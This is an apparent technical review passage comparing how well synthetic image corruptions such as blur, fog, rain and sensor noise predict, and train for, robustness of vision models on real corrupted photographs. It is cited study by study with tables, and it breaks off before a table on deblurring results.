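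For object detection (finding objects and drawing boxes around them), *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found that the mean scores of 61 detectors on ordinary corruptions correlated strongly with their mean scores on 3D corruptions. The detectors failed almost completely on some of the 3D corruptions, including fog and two types of motion blur. The detection half of the benchmark contains only synthetic corruptions, so the correlation shows only that the 3D corruptions, which take more work to simulate, rank detectors in much the same order as the ordinary ones.

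### Photographs taken by blind people

Blur does appear in VizWiz-Classification, a test set of 8,900 photographs that blind people took with their phones to find out what was in front of them. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari describe the set, which has labels for 200 ImageNet classes, in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*. Nobody staged the flaws or searched for them, so they occur about as often as they do when blind people use a service that describes their photographs.

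Five crowdworkers judged the quality of most of the photographs, and a flaw counts if at least two of them noticed it. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 ImageNet classifiers: 30 standard ones, 60 with a robustness intervention and 10 trained on more data. The table shows roughly how much accuracy the classifiers lost on average on flawed photographs, compared with photographs labelled as having no flaws.

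| Flaw | Photographs | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 |
| Blurred | 2,528 | 6.0 |
| Badly framed | 3,755 | 7.5 |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 |
| Rotated | 1,112 | 14.6 |
| Obscured | 169 | 17.5 |
| Any of these | 5,193 | 10.3 |

Blur lowers accuracy surprisingly little here. The most accurate classifier, VOLO, got 56.9% of the blurred photographs right and 59.7% of those without flaws, a difference of 2.8 points. By comparison, ResNet-50 was about 35 points less accurate on the Flickr photographs than on clean ImageNet images.

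Blur may do more harm than the table suggests, because at least half of the photographs in the "no flaws" comparison group are also labelled as having a flaw. There are 3,949 photographs labelled "no flaws" and 5,193 labelled with at least one flaw, but only 7,147 photographs have quality labels. At least 1,995 must therefore have both labels, presumably because two workers saw a flaw and two others saw none.

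Subject matter also affects the figures. VOLO was right on 51.8% of all flawed photographs, but its average over the six flaws, weighted by the number of photographs with each, is 54.4%. The figures can differ only because the second counts a photograph once for each of its flaws, so VOLO must have done better on photographs with several flaws than on those with one. The extra flaws are unlikely to have helped, so the worst photographs probably happen to show things that are easy to recognise. Blur may look less harmful for the same reason.

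Average accuracy fell by 41.9 points from ImageNet to the flawed photographs, but it also fell by 31.6 points from ImageNet to the photographs labelled as having no flaws. About three quarters of the loss therefore seems to come from natural dataset shift rather than from the flaws. Dataset shift could also account for most of the loss on the Flickr photographs.

### Synthetic blur and blur on blind people's phones

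Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari compared 90 of the classifiers on ImageNet-C and their own photographs. For each extra point of accuracy on synthetic blur, the classifiers gained 0.42 points on photographs with real blur. The gain was 0.69 points for brightness (tested on photographs that were too bright) and 0.56 points for all corruptions together. They concluded that progress on ImageNet-C doesn't guarantee a comparable gain on real images.

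The slope for blur is close to the third of a point found across nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' classifiers. The two studies used different photographs and mostly different models, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that improvements on synthetic blur shrink by more than half on real blur. The two figures aren't precisely comparable, though, because the 90 classifiers differ a lot in clean accuracy, which affects the slope.

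A shallow slope doesn't mean that ImageNet-C ranks the classifiers badly. The slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads:

$$\text{slope} = r \times \frac{\text{spread of the real scores}}{\text{spread of the synthetic scores}}$$

If the synthetic scores vary twice as much as the real ones, a slope of 0.42 corresponds to a correlation of 0.84. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari published neither the correlations nor the spreads, so their study shows how much of a gain on synthetic corruptions carries over to real ones, but not how well the two rankings agree.

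Their results on effective robustness are more discouraging. The table shows how many points each group of classifiers lies above or below the trend line.

| Group | From ImageNet to all the photographs | From unflawed to flawed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Robustness intervention | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| More training data | 3.7 | 0.1 |

They take this to mean that robustness interventions give no robustness on these photographs, and suspect that the methods were tuned too closely to ImageNet-C. The first column is slightly more favorable to the interventions. Weighted by group size, its figures nearly sum to zero, as they would if the line had been fitted to all 100 classifiers instead of only the standard ones. More than half of the classifiers used to fit it would then have an intervention themselves. Classifiers with an intervention are 1.4 points better than the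 standard ones. They include adversarially trained networks, which did badly on real blur in the Flickr study and may have lowered the group's average.

In the second column, however, no group stands out. Training on more data helped classifiers handle photographs taken by blind people in general, but hardly helped them handle the flaws themselves. The flawed and unflawed groups overlap, which would hide part of any difference between them, but probably wouldn't hide a large difference.

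### Camera settings under control

A studio experiment avoids the problem of differing subjects. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) photographed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room, varying the shutter speed, aperture and ISO setting (the sensor's sensitivity to light) and switching the ceiling lamps on or off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. Its test half shows each of 1,000 pictures under 27 manual settings and under automatic exposure, with the lamps on and off, so any difference in accuracy between two settings must come from the camera or the light.

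The brightest combination of settings gives about 160,000 times the recorded exposure of the darkest, and some photographs show nothing recognisable. The faults are mainly wrong exposure and, at high ISO, sensor noise. There is little blur because the picture on the screen is flat and doesn't move, so a slow shutter can't smear it and a wide aperture can't put its background out of focus.

Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the screen is also a weakness, because real objects interact with light in ways that a display doesn't. A display also gives off its own light, so switching off the lamps doesn't make the pictured objects dark, and the experiment imitates a street at night poorly.

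The table gives the percentage accuracy of seven of the eleven networks tested. "Best setting" is the manual setting that gave the highest accuracy on the test photographs.

| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
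| ResNet-152 | 87.6 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 83.3 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 86.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

Photographing a screen by itself lowers accuracy only a little. The plain ResNet-50 lost 6 points with a good camera setting, but 36 on average across settings. The camera's automatic exposure was even worse for this network. OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2, both trained on very large image collections, lost much less, though still at least 15 points on average over the manual settings.

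Across the eleven networks, accuracy on the original pictures correlates at 0.91 with average accuracy on the photographs taken under manual settings, and each extra point on the originals goes with about 2.6 extra points on the photographs. Almost any synthetic benchmark could therefore seem to predict robustness to these camera faults, because networks that are more accurate in general would tend to do better on both. Baek and colleagues don't report ImageNet-C scores for the eleven networks, so their results can't show whether those scores predict anything that accuracy on the originals doesn't.

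### Two results for the same augmentations

The results for networks trained with DeepAugment and AugMix are more informative, but they conflict. In one experiment, Baek and colleagues further trained a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with different kinds of augmentation. In some runs, they replaced half of those pictures with ImageNet-ES photographs from a different set of pictures than the one used for testing. The table shows the resulting accuracies in per cent.

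| Further training | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| With colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| With colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| With real camera variations | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| With all of these | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Synthetic augmentation and real camera variations each seem to have helped with their own kind of corruption and done little for the other. DeepAugment and AugMix added nearly 6 points on ImageNet-C but slightly lowered accuracy on the real photographs. Training with real camera variations added 6 points on ImageNet-ES and less than 1 on ImageNet-C. Baek and colleagues emphasise that the real variations helped on both, but the gain on ImageNet-C is small enough to be chance, and adding real variations to the colour changes slightly lowered the ImageNet-C score.

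The results were different for the already trained network in the earlier table, which used the same two augmentations. It was 11.2 points more accurate than the plain ResNet-50 over the manual settings and 21.1 points more accurate under automatic exposure. It also beat ResNet-152 by 7.1 points over the manual settings, despite being slightly less accurate on the original pictures, so better overall accuracy can't explain the gain.

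Baek and colleagues list this network as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which might account for part of the improvement. But the listing may be a mistake, because they got the network from Hendrycks and colleagues, who treated pretraining and the two augmentations as separate interventions. The amount of training is a more likely reason for the conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues used the augmentations while training on 1.3 million images, whereas the further training used only 1,000. A short final round of augmentation may be enough to improve the network on ImageNet-C's noise and pixelation but not on bad exposure.

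The result for the fully trained network deserves more weight, because it comes from using the augmentations as their inventors intended. It suggests that the augmentations help with real exposure faults as well as real blur, but 11 points should be treated as an upper estimate because of the uncertainty over pretraining.

### Vision-language models

Researchers have begun to test vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, for robustness to corruption. The recent benchmarks use synthetic corruptions, and a limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tested these models on photographs with real ones.

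Two studies of vision-language models suggest that the results for classifiers may not carry over to them. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that these models are especially sensitive to spatial changes and to resampling (rebuilding the image on a different grid of pixels), which play little part in ImageNet-C. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes the models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain many examples of them. It therefore concentrates on noise, motion and defocus blur, and snow, which affect the models more.

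The same study shows why a small drop in performance can be misleading. The researchers measured the effect of corruption at several stages inside the models, and the final answers appeared the most robust. They attributed this to the models not using much of the visual information in their answers. A model that answers from the wording of the question alone will give the same answer whether the photograph is sharp or blurred. Any comparison of synthetic and real corruptions for these models would have to include questions that can't be answered without the image.

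Some evidence about real camera effects comes from the image encoders on which such models depend. The OpenCLIP network in the studio experiment lost an average of 17 points over the manual settings. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises a finding by Ramos and colleagues that encoders also pick up traces of how a camera took and processed an image, and that these traces can outweigh the content. VizWiz-Classification would be an obvious next test because its photographs already have labels for both objects and flaws, and the people who took them wanted to know what they showed.

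## Recognition models trained on synthetic corruption and tested on real corruption

So far, synthetic corruptions have mostly served as a test. They can also serve as training data, provided that training on artificial fog, for example, improves a network's performance in real fog.

Most researchers use fine-tuning, in which they take a network already trained on clean images and train it a little longer on altered ones. To find out whether training on synthetic fog helps with real fog, they need to test the network on photographs taken in real fog. Ideally, they also compare it with a control network that gets the same extra training on the same images without the added fog. Otherwise, part of any gain could come from the extra training itself.

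### From one simulated blur to another

*Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* gives detailed results for blur, but only simulated blur. The researchers took VGG-16, a network already trained on sharp ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned it for three passes through the training set with various mixtures of sharp and blurred images. They simulated defocus with discs 2 to 8 pixels in radius, a moving subject with straight lines, and camera shake with random curved paths. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

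| Test images | Original network | Sharp and defocused (four strengths) | Sharp and camera shake | Strong defocus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 16.1 |
| Strong defocus | 61.0 | 87.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 28.0 |

The original network lost 30 points under strong defocus. Training on defocus regained 26 of them, and training on camera shake regained 21, although the camera-shake images contained no defocus. Defocus training regained only 12 of the 22 points lost to camera shake, and it made the network slightly worse on horizontal motion. Perhaps this is because the random curved path of camera shake can be compact like a disc or nearly straight, whereas the disc of defocus never resembles a line.

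The strength of the training blur mattered too. Training on sharp images and images blurred with a disc of radius 4 raised accuracy at radius 8 only from 61.0% to 66.9%. Training at radius 8 instead raised accuracy at radius 4 from 81.5% to 85.4%.

The network in the last column was trained without sharp images. It did best on strong defocus but could hardly recognise a sharp photograph. The ImageNet networks trained on a single blur in the 204-model study had a milder form of the same problem.

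The mixed networks' accuracy on sharp images hardly changed, so extra training alone can't explain their gains. But the blurred test images were all synthetic. Software made each one by applying a single kernel to the whole picture, regardless of how far away each object was. Robustness evidently can carry over from one kind of synthetic blur to another, but these tests don't show whether it carries over to real blur.

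### Detectors and real camera shake

*Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) includes a test on real camera blur. The researchers fine-tuned object detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with boxes around the objects, after blurring 90% of the images. They simulated the path of a shaking camera to create the blur, rather than using a straight line as ImageNet-C does. At each step, the simulated camera gets a random push and a pull back towards its starting point, and sometimes a sudden jerk. Varying the type of shake and the length of exposure gave 180,000 blur kernels.

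Their real test set, RealBlur, comes from two cameras with linked shutters, one taking a short exposure and the other a long one, so each blurred photograph has a sharp counterpart. The Flickr photographs have no such counterparts. Two other sets, GOPRO and REDS, contain blur made by averaging video frames. The score is mean average precision (mAP), from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the reference box is at least 0.5.

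| Fine-tuning | RealBlur, sharp | RealBlur, blurred | GOPRO, blurred | REDS, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 29.0 | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| AugMix without shifts or rotations | 43.9 | 29.6 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Synthetic blur | 40.9 | 35.6 | 26.5 | 29.2 |
| Synthetic blur, kernels off centre | 40.5 | 34.5 | 25.7 | 28.8 |
| Synthetic blur and AugMix | 42.8 | 36.8 | 27.1 | 28.7 |

Real camera shake lowered the original detector's score by 13.4 points. Training on synthetic blur recovered 6.6 of those points, about half, while AugMix alone recovered only 0.6. This is strong evidence that robustness to synthetic blur carries over to real blur, because the sharp and blurred photographs show the same scenes and the AugMix network controls for augmentation in general.

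The AugMix result differs from that of the Flickr study, where the same method reduced a classifier's errors on real blur by 4.3 points. One possible reason is that the control leaves out shifts and rotations, and the shifted copies make AugMix's images look slightly blurred. The tasks and amounts of training also differ.

The blur kernels have to be centred because an off-centre kernel shifts every object away from its bounding box, and the detector then learns from wrong positions. ImageNet-C's blurs have the same flaw, which harms detectors but not classifiers. Off-centre kernels lowered the detector's score by 1.2 points on RealBlur and by as much as 8 to 10 points on the most severe synthetic blur.

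These photographs had no hand-drawn boxes, so the researchers used a more accurate detector's predictions on the sharp versions as reference boxes. The scores therefore measure agreement with that detector. Its mistakes should affect the absolute scores more than the differences between rows, because every network is scored against the same boxes.

Synthetic tests would have been slightly misleading about which training method was best. Adding AugMix to blur training did not improve scores on synthetically blurred COCO images, but it raised them by 1.2 points on RealBlur and 0.5 on GOPRO, and lowered them by 0.5 on REDS.

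### Moving objects in averaged video frames

When an object moves and the camera doesn't, the object blurs while its background stays sharp. *Retrieval Robust to Object Motion Blur* (Zou, Pollefeys and Rozumnyi, 2024) studies this case for image retrieval, where a program receives one picture of an object and has to find others of it in a large collection.

They trained their network on about 95,000 computer-generated images of 792 objects moving in straight lines in front of photographed backgrounds. For the real test, they moved 35 other objects in front of a GoPro camera and recorded 139 videos at 240 frames per second. They then averaged up to 200 consecutive frames to make each blurred picture, which gave 13,093 pictures.

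Averaging works because the shutter stays open for the whole of each frame, leaving no gaps between frames. An average of 24 frames approximates a single exposure of 24/240 (one tenth) of a second. The movement is real, with curves and accelerations that the training images lack. But software still creates the blur, and averaging removes much of the noise that a camera would record in a single exposure. These images are therefore more realistic than filtered photographs, but not quite examples of real corruption.

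The table gives the mean average precision of Zou and colleagues' network and of three existing retrieval methods, which they retrained on the same synthetic images.

| Network | Synthetic test | Real videos |
|---|---|---|
| New method, trained on sharp images only | 27.6 | 40.2 |
| New method, trained with blur | 91.8 | 62.9 |
| DELG | 81.7 | 54.8 |
| DOLG | 83.0 | 54.6 |
| Token | 84.8 | 43.3 |

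Training with blur improved the new method by 64 points on synthetic images and 23 on the real videos. On the videos, the gain was 8 points for searches that started from a nearly sharp picture and 35 for those that started from a picture at the second-highest of six blur levels. The network trained only on sharp images is a useful control because it has the same design. However, Zou and colleagues did not compare blur with any other kind of augmentation.

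The synthetic test predicted the gain from training with blur much better than it predicted how the existing methods would rank on real videos. Token was the best of the three methods on synthetic images but the worst by 11 points on the real videos, so a team choosing by the synthetic score would have picked the method that did worst on real blur. Three methods are too few to calculate a meaningful correlation.

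Zou and colleagues also searched for a ball in frames from a YouTube football video, where any blur came from the camera that filmed the match. They show examples of successful searches but give no scores.

### Fog that thickens with distance

ImageNet-C's fog formula ignores distance. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard optical model of daytime fog instead:

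$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A\,\bigl(1 - t(x)\bigr), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here J(x) is the colour of pixel x in clear weather, I(x) is its colour in fog, and A is the colour of the fog. The transmission t(x) is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with the distance d(x), and a larger β means thicker fog.

For example, suppose β is 0.01 per metre and the fog has a brightness of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In clear weather, a dark car has a brightness of 0.2 and a white van has a brightness of 0.8.

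| Distance | Transmission | Dark car | White van | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 100 m | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 300 m | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

At 100 metres, for instance, the car's brightness is 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.63, or 0.64. Visibility is the distance at which transmission falls to 0.05, so it is about 3/β, or 300 metres here.

The formula needs a distance for every pixel. Cityscapes has pairs of pictures taken by two cameras side by side. Software can estimate distances from these pairs, but the estimates contain errors and large holes. Sakaridis and colleagues divided each picture into small patches, treated each patch as a flat surface, and filled in missing distances from nearby patches of similar colour. They called the resulting dataset Foggy Cityscapes.

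"Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data" took a segmentation network trained on 2,975 clear Cityscapes images and fine-tuned it on 498 Cityscapes images with synthetic fog added. On Foggy Driving, a test set of 101 real foggy images, about half taken with a phone around Zurich and half from the web, fine-tuning raised mIoU from 34.9% to 37.8%. For a stronger network, RefineNet, mIoU rose from 44.3% to 46.3%. In a smaller object detection test on 33 of the real images, fine-tuning on the lighter of two synthetic fogs raised average precision for cars from 30.5 to 35.3 but did not change it for people.

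Some of the 2.9-point gain may not come from the fog. The first network had trained on crops 1,396 pixels wide, but limited memory forced the researchers to fine-tune it on 756-pixel crops and test it on 700-pixel crops. Fine-tuning could have helped partly by getting the network used to smaller crops. The gain is measured against the network before fine-tuning, rather than against one fine-tuned on the same 498 pictures without fog.

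The training schedule also mattered more than the quality of the synthetic fog. With a constant learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) instead of a gradually falling one, the fine-tuned network scored 34.4%, slightly below its score without fine-tuning. Replacing the careful filling of holes with a crude method lowered the score by only 1.6 points.

Training on synthetic fog can improve performance on real fog even without human labels. RefineNet's score on real fog rose from 46.3% to 49.7% after training on 20,000 more pictures with added fog, labeled with a network's predictions on the clear versions.

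### Better fog or new streets?

In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) avoided missing distances by adding fog to Synscapes, a set of 25,000 computer-generated street scenes with exact distances. They trained networks on the resulting Foggy Synscapes or on Foggy Cityscapes, then tested them on Foggy Driving and on 40 pictures of dense fog from Foggy Zurich. The table gives mIoU in per cent for RefineNet and a smaller, faster network, BiSeNet.

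| Fine-tuning images | RefineNet, Foggy Driving | RefineNet, Foggy Zurich | BiSeNet, Foggy Driving | BiSeNet, Foggy Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3 | 34.6 | 27.2 | 16.1 |
| 498 from Foggy Cityscapes | 46.1 | 36.9 | 30.3 | 25.0 |
| 498 from Foggy Synscapes | 48.6 | 42.7 | 31.8 | 27.6 |
| 24,500 from Foggy Synscapes | 48.4 | 40.3 | 30.9 | 27.8 |
| Both kinds | 50.7 | 41.4 | 35.2 | 30.9 |

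Hahner and colleagues attribute the advantage of Foggy Synscapes to its better fog. Their comparison used 498 images from each source, so the number of images can't explain the advantage. But the networks had already trained on Cityscapes streets, while the Synscapes streets were new to them, and any new street scenes might have helped even without better fog. The comparison doesn't include fine-tuning on the clear versions of the Synscapes images, which would separate the two explanations.

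The effect of fog density is another reason for doubt. The best results with Foggy Synscapes came from the lightest artificial fog, with a visibility of 600 metres, even on the dense fog of Foggy Zurich. The two thickest artificial fogs sometimes left networks worse than before fine-tuning. If the gain came from resemblance to real fog, thicker fog should have helped more on Foggy Zurich, unless networks learn poorly from images in which little is visible.

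The small test sets are a further problem, because mIoU gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. Training on Foggy Cityscapes raised RefineNet's score on Foggy Zurich by 2.3 points, but buses and motorcycles account for about 95% of that gain, and the 40 test images contain only 135 vehicles of all kinds. The network also got worse at recognising sky and vegetation. The 8.1-point gain from Foggy Synscapes is more convincing, since it includes large improvements on buildings, walls, fences, vegetation and sky.

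*Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) suggests that training on synthetic fog alone helps little in dense real fog. On the 21 foggiest pictures in Foggy Driving, fine-tuning on Foggy Cityscapes or an improved version of it raised RefineNet's mIoU from 35.8% to 36.1% at most. The researchers did much better by adding unlabelled pictures of real fog. They first fine-tuned the network on light synthetic fog and had it label 1,556 pictures of light real fog. They then trained it on those pictures and denser synthetic fog. When they added another stage and artificially thickened the real fog, mIoU reached 43.0% on the 21 pictures and 46.8% on Foggy Zurich.

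The unlabelled pictures came from the same camera and region as the Foggy Zurich test, so the network may have improved by adapting to both. That can't be the whole explanation, because it also improved on the 21 pictures, which came from different cameras.

### Rain, drop by drop

Rain is harder to simulate than fog because nearby drops are visible individually. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, treated near and distant drops separately. Distant drops, each smaller than a pixel, act together like thin fog, with a transmission of

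$$t = e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}\,d}$$

where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and d the distance in kilometres. In heavy rain of 50 mm per hour, about 65% of an object's light gets through 100 metres of rain. That corresponds to a visibility of about 700 metres, slightly clearer than the lightest fog in Foggy Cityscapes.

For nearer drops, a physical simulator calculates the path each one takes while the shutter is open. The software picks a matching streak from a database of computer-rendered rain streaks, bends it to fit that path, colours it with the light the drop would gather from its surroundings, and puts it out of focus if the drop is close to the lens. In a test of realism, 35 people rated images of rain on a scale from 0 to 1. Real photographs averaged 0.78, these images 0.57 and the best earlier simulation 0.41.

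An extended study, *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), compared this rendering with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns from examples to make clear photographs look rainy. The researchers fine-tuned recognition networks on 1,000 clear pictures with added rain, then tested them on pictures taken in real rain. Both sets of pictures came from nuScenes, a driving dataset.

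| Fine-tuning | Detection, clear | Detection, rain | Segmentation, clear | Segmentation, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 16.3 | 40.8 | 18.7 |
| Rendered rain | 33.5 | 19.7 | 39.0 | 25.6 |
| GAN rain | 32.3 | 18.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Both | 30.6 | 19.7 | not tested | not tested |

The scores are average precisions in per cent. The researchers report improvements from rendered rain of 20.7% for detection and 36.9% for segmentation, but these are relative to the low starting scores. The gains are 3.4 and 6.9 percentage points. Halder and colleagues also report their gains, 15% and 35%, relative to performance in rain before fine-tuning.

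Rendered rain improved detection more than GAN rain did, even though the GAN was trained on thousands of real rainy images from nuScenes and the renderer used none. Combining them brought no further gain in rain and lowered performance in clear weather by 2 points.

Neither the detector nor the segmentation network was compared with a control fine-tuned on the same 1,000 pictures without rendered rain. The detector trained on rendered rain also improved by 1.0 point in clear weather, so perhaps a third of its gain in rain came from extra training on nuScenes pictures. The segmentation network got slightly worse in clear weather, so extra training is unlikely to explain its larger gain in rain, but that gain was measured on only 25 rainy pictures. The researchers call the improvements "still quite modest". In a third task, depth estimation, training on rendered rain made no difference on real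 rainy pictures.

One likely limitation is that the rendering adds drops and haze but leaves the road dry. In real rain, wet roads reflect headlights, cars and buildings.

### Noise in dim light

The newest experiments concern low light. A limited search found no comparable training experiments from 2025 or 2026 for blur, fog or rain.

*Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) tested whether more realistic noise makes better training data. The researchers darkened images, added different kinds of synthetic noise, and trained one YOLOv11n object detector on each kind for 100 epochs. They then tested the detectors on real low-light frames from a Sony camera at its highest ISO setting. The detector trained on their own noise had the highest average precision however strictly they defined a correct box, and the detector trained without noise performed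 poorly.

They infer that their noise most closely resembles real noise. That is plausible, but better training results don't prove it, because a less realistic noise could train a better detector if it were more varied or had a more suitable strength.

*A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging* (2026) shows more clearly which details matter by removing parts of its simulation one at a time. A SPAD (single-photon avalanche diode) sensor detects individual particles of light. The simulation includes shot noise and sensor faults, mainly dark counts, which are detections that occur without any light.

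Networks trained on the full simulation were more accurate on real images than networks trained on rendered scenes with shot noise alone, by 10.9 points at the brightest of three light levels, 28.1 at the middle one and 56.3 at the dimmest. Leaving out only the dark counts reduced accuracy on real images to 85.9%, 62.5% and 32.8% at the three levels. The position of the dark counts also mattered, since some pixels produce more of them than others. At 0.15 lux, spreading the same average number evenly over the sensor reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 73.4%. Leaving out crosstalk, in which one pixel sets off its neighbour, never reduced accuracy by more than 6.3 points.

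Each of these accuracies and differences is a multiple of 1/64, to within rounding, so the real test probably had only 64 images at each light level. An accuracy of 80% on 64 images has a standard error of 5 points. The effect of dark counts in dim light is far too large to be due to chance, but the effect of crosstalk could be.

ImageNet-C has shot noise but nothing like dark counts or a fixed pattern of bad pixels. Ordinary cameras have related faults, but sensors that count individual photons are unusual, so these effects may differ in size on phones.

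### Comparing the gains

The table collects the main gains on real images, in points of each study's own score.

| Corruption and task | Study | Real test | Score before and after | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shake, detection | *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* | RealBlur | 29.0, 35.6 | 6.6 | Original network; AugMix alone gained 0.6 |
| Object motion, retrieval | Zou and colleagues | 139 videos, averaged frames | 40.2, 62.9 | 22.6 | Same design trained on sharp images |
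| Fog, segmentation | Sakaridis and colleagues | 101 pictures | 34.9, 37.8 | 2.9 | Original network |
| Dense fog, segmentation | Hahner and colleagues | 40 pictures | 34.6, 42.7 | 8.1 | Original network |
| Rain, detection | *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* | 609 pictures | 16.3, 19.7 | 3.4 | Original network |
| Rain, segmentation | *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* | 25 pictures | 18.7, 25.6 | 6.9 | Original network |
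| Sensor noise, recognition | *A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging* | Probably 64 pictures per light level | not given | 10.9 to 56.3 | Training with shot noise alone |

These numbers can't be used to rank the corruptions by how well training transfers. A point of retrieval precision isn't equivalent to a point of mIoU, and a network that starts at 16% has more room to improve than one that starts at 44%. The baseline in the last row also isn't a network trained on clean images.

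A somewhat fairer measure is the share of lost performance that training regains, which is about half for camera shake, a fifth for detection in rain and a third for segmentation in rain. But only RealBlur shows the same scenes with and without the corruption. The clear and rainy nuScenes pictures come from different drives, so some of the loss in rain may have other causes, such as different streets or traffic. Neither real fog test set has clear counterparts, so the loss caused by fog is unknown.

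All the gains in the table also come from groups presenting their own simulator or training method. They had good reason to tune it well, and simulators that fail on real images are less likely to be published. A team that applies one of these methods to its own camera will probably see a smaller benefit.

Even so, every study in the table found some improvement on real images, and for blur, the AugMix control makes it hard to attribute the gain to augmentation in general. The evidence for fog and rain is weaker, mainly because those studies lack matching controls. For fog, a control would be easy to add without taking new photographs. Synscapes has a clear version of every foggy image, so researchers could fine-tune one network on the clear images and another on the foggy ones, then test both on Foggy Zurich.

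## Image restoration models trained on synthetic blur and noise

Image restoration models, such as deblurring and denoising models, estimate what a degraded photograph would have looked like without the degradation. Most learn from pairs of degraded and clean images, and researchers have usually made the degraded image in each pair with software.

Restoration is a harder test of synthetic corruption than classification. A classifier only has to produce a label, so it can ignore details such as how a street lamp smears or how grainy a blurred wall looks. A restoration model has to estimate every pixel by undoing the kind of degradation it was trained on. In *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring*, Rim, Kim and colleagues (2022) report that models trained on the usual synthetic datasets often fail on real blur, and they measure which details of the synthesis caused these failures.

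The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). With pixel values from 0 to 1, it compares the restored image x̂ with the clean image x over all N values:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A typical error of 0.025 per value gives 32 dB. Higher scores are better. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 1 dB cuts the squared error by about 20%, and an increase of 3 dB halves it.

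### A camera that records each blur twice

To compare real and synthetic blur of the same moment, Rim and colleagues built a camera with one lens and a beam splitter, which divides the light between two sensors. The first sensor takes a single exposure of 0.1 seconds, which blurs because the camera is handheld. The second takes nine sharp frames of 0.005 seconds each. The first sensor sits behind a filter that passes 5% of the light, which offsets its twenty times longer exposure.

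Averaging the nine sharp frames gives a synthetic version of the real blurred photograph, and the middle frame is the sharp image a deblurring model should recover. Software corrects small differences in position and colour between the two sensors. The resulting dataset, RSBlur, has 13,358 real blurred images of 697 outdoor scenes.

Rim and colleagues list four ways in which averaged video frames, like those in GOPRO and REDS, differ from real blur.

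- Gaps between frames: nine frames of 0.005 seconds cover less than half of the 0.1-second exposure, so a moving light leaves a row of dots instead of a streak. Software can fill the gaps by estimating the frames in between.
- Saturated pixels: a sensor can't record anything brighter than its maximum. Suppose a lamp three times that bright crosses a dark pixel during four of the nine frames. In a real long exposure the pixel collects 4 × 3/9, or 1.33 times the maximum, and comes out pure white. Each sharp frame has already cut the lamp down to 1, so the average is only 0.44.
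- Noise: averaging nine frames reduces their random noise to about a third, and averaging in estimated frames reduces it further. A real blurred photograph keeps all the noise of its single exposure.
- Camera processing: a camera converts the sensor's readings into a finished picture, changing both the blur and the noise on the way.

Part of that processing is a brightness curve that lightens dark tones. If a pixel receives white light for half the exposure and no light for the other half, it collects half the maximum light, which a typical curve converts to a stored value of about 0.73. Averaging the stored values of the sharp frames gives 0.5 instead, so the software has to undo the curve before averaging and reapply it afterwards.

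### Scores on real blur as the synthesis improves

Rim and colleagues trained the same deblurring network, SRN-DeblurNet, on different versions of the synthetic images and tested it on 3,360 real blurred photographs. The table gives the average PSNR in dB for all the photographs, and separately for those with and without many saturated pixels.

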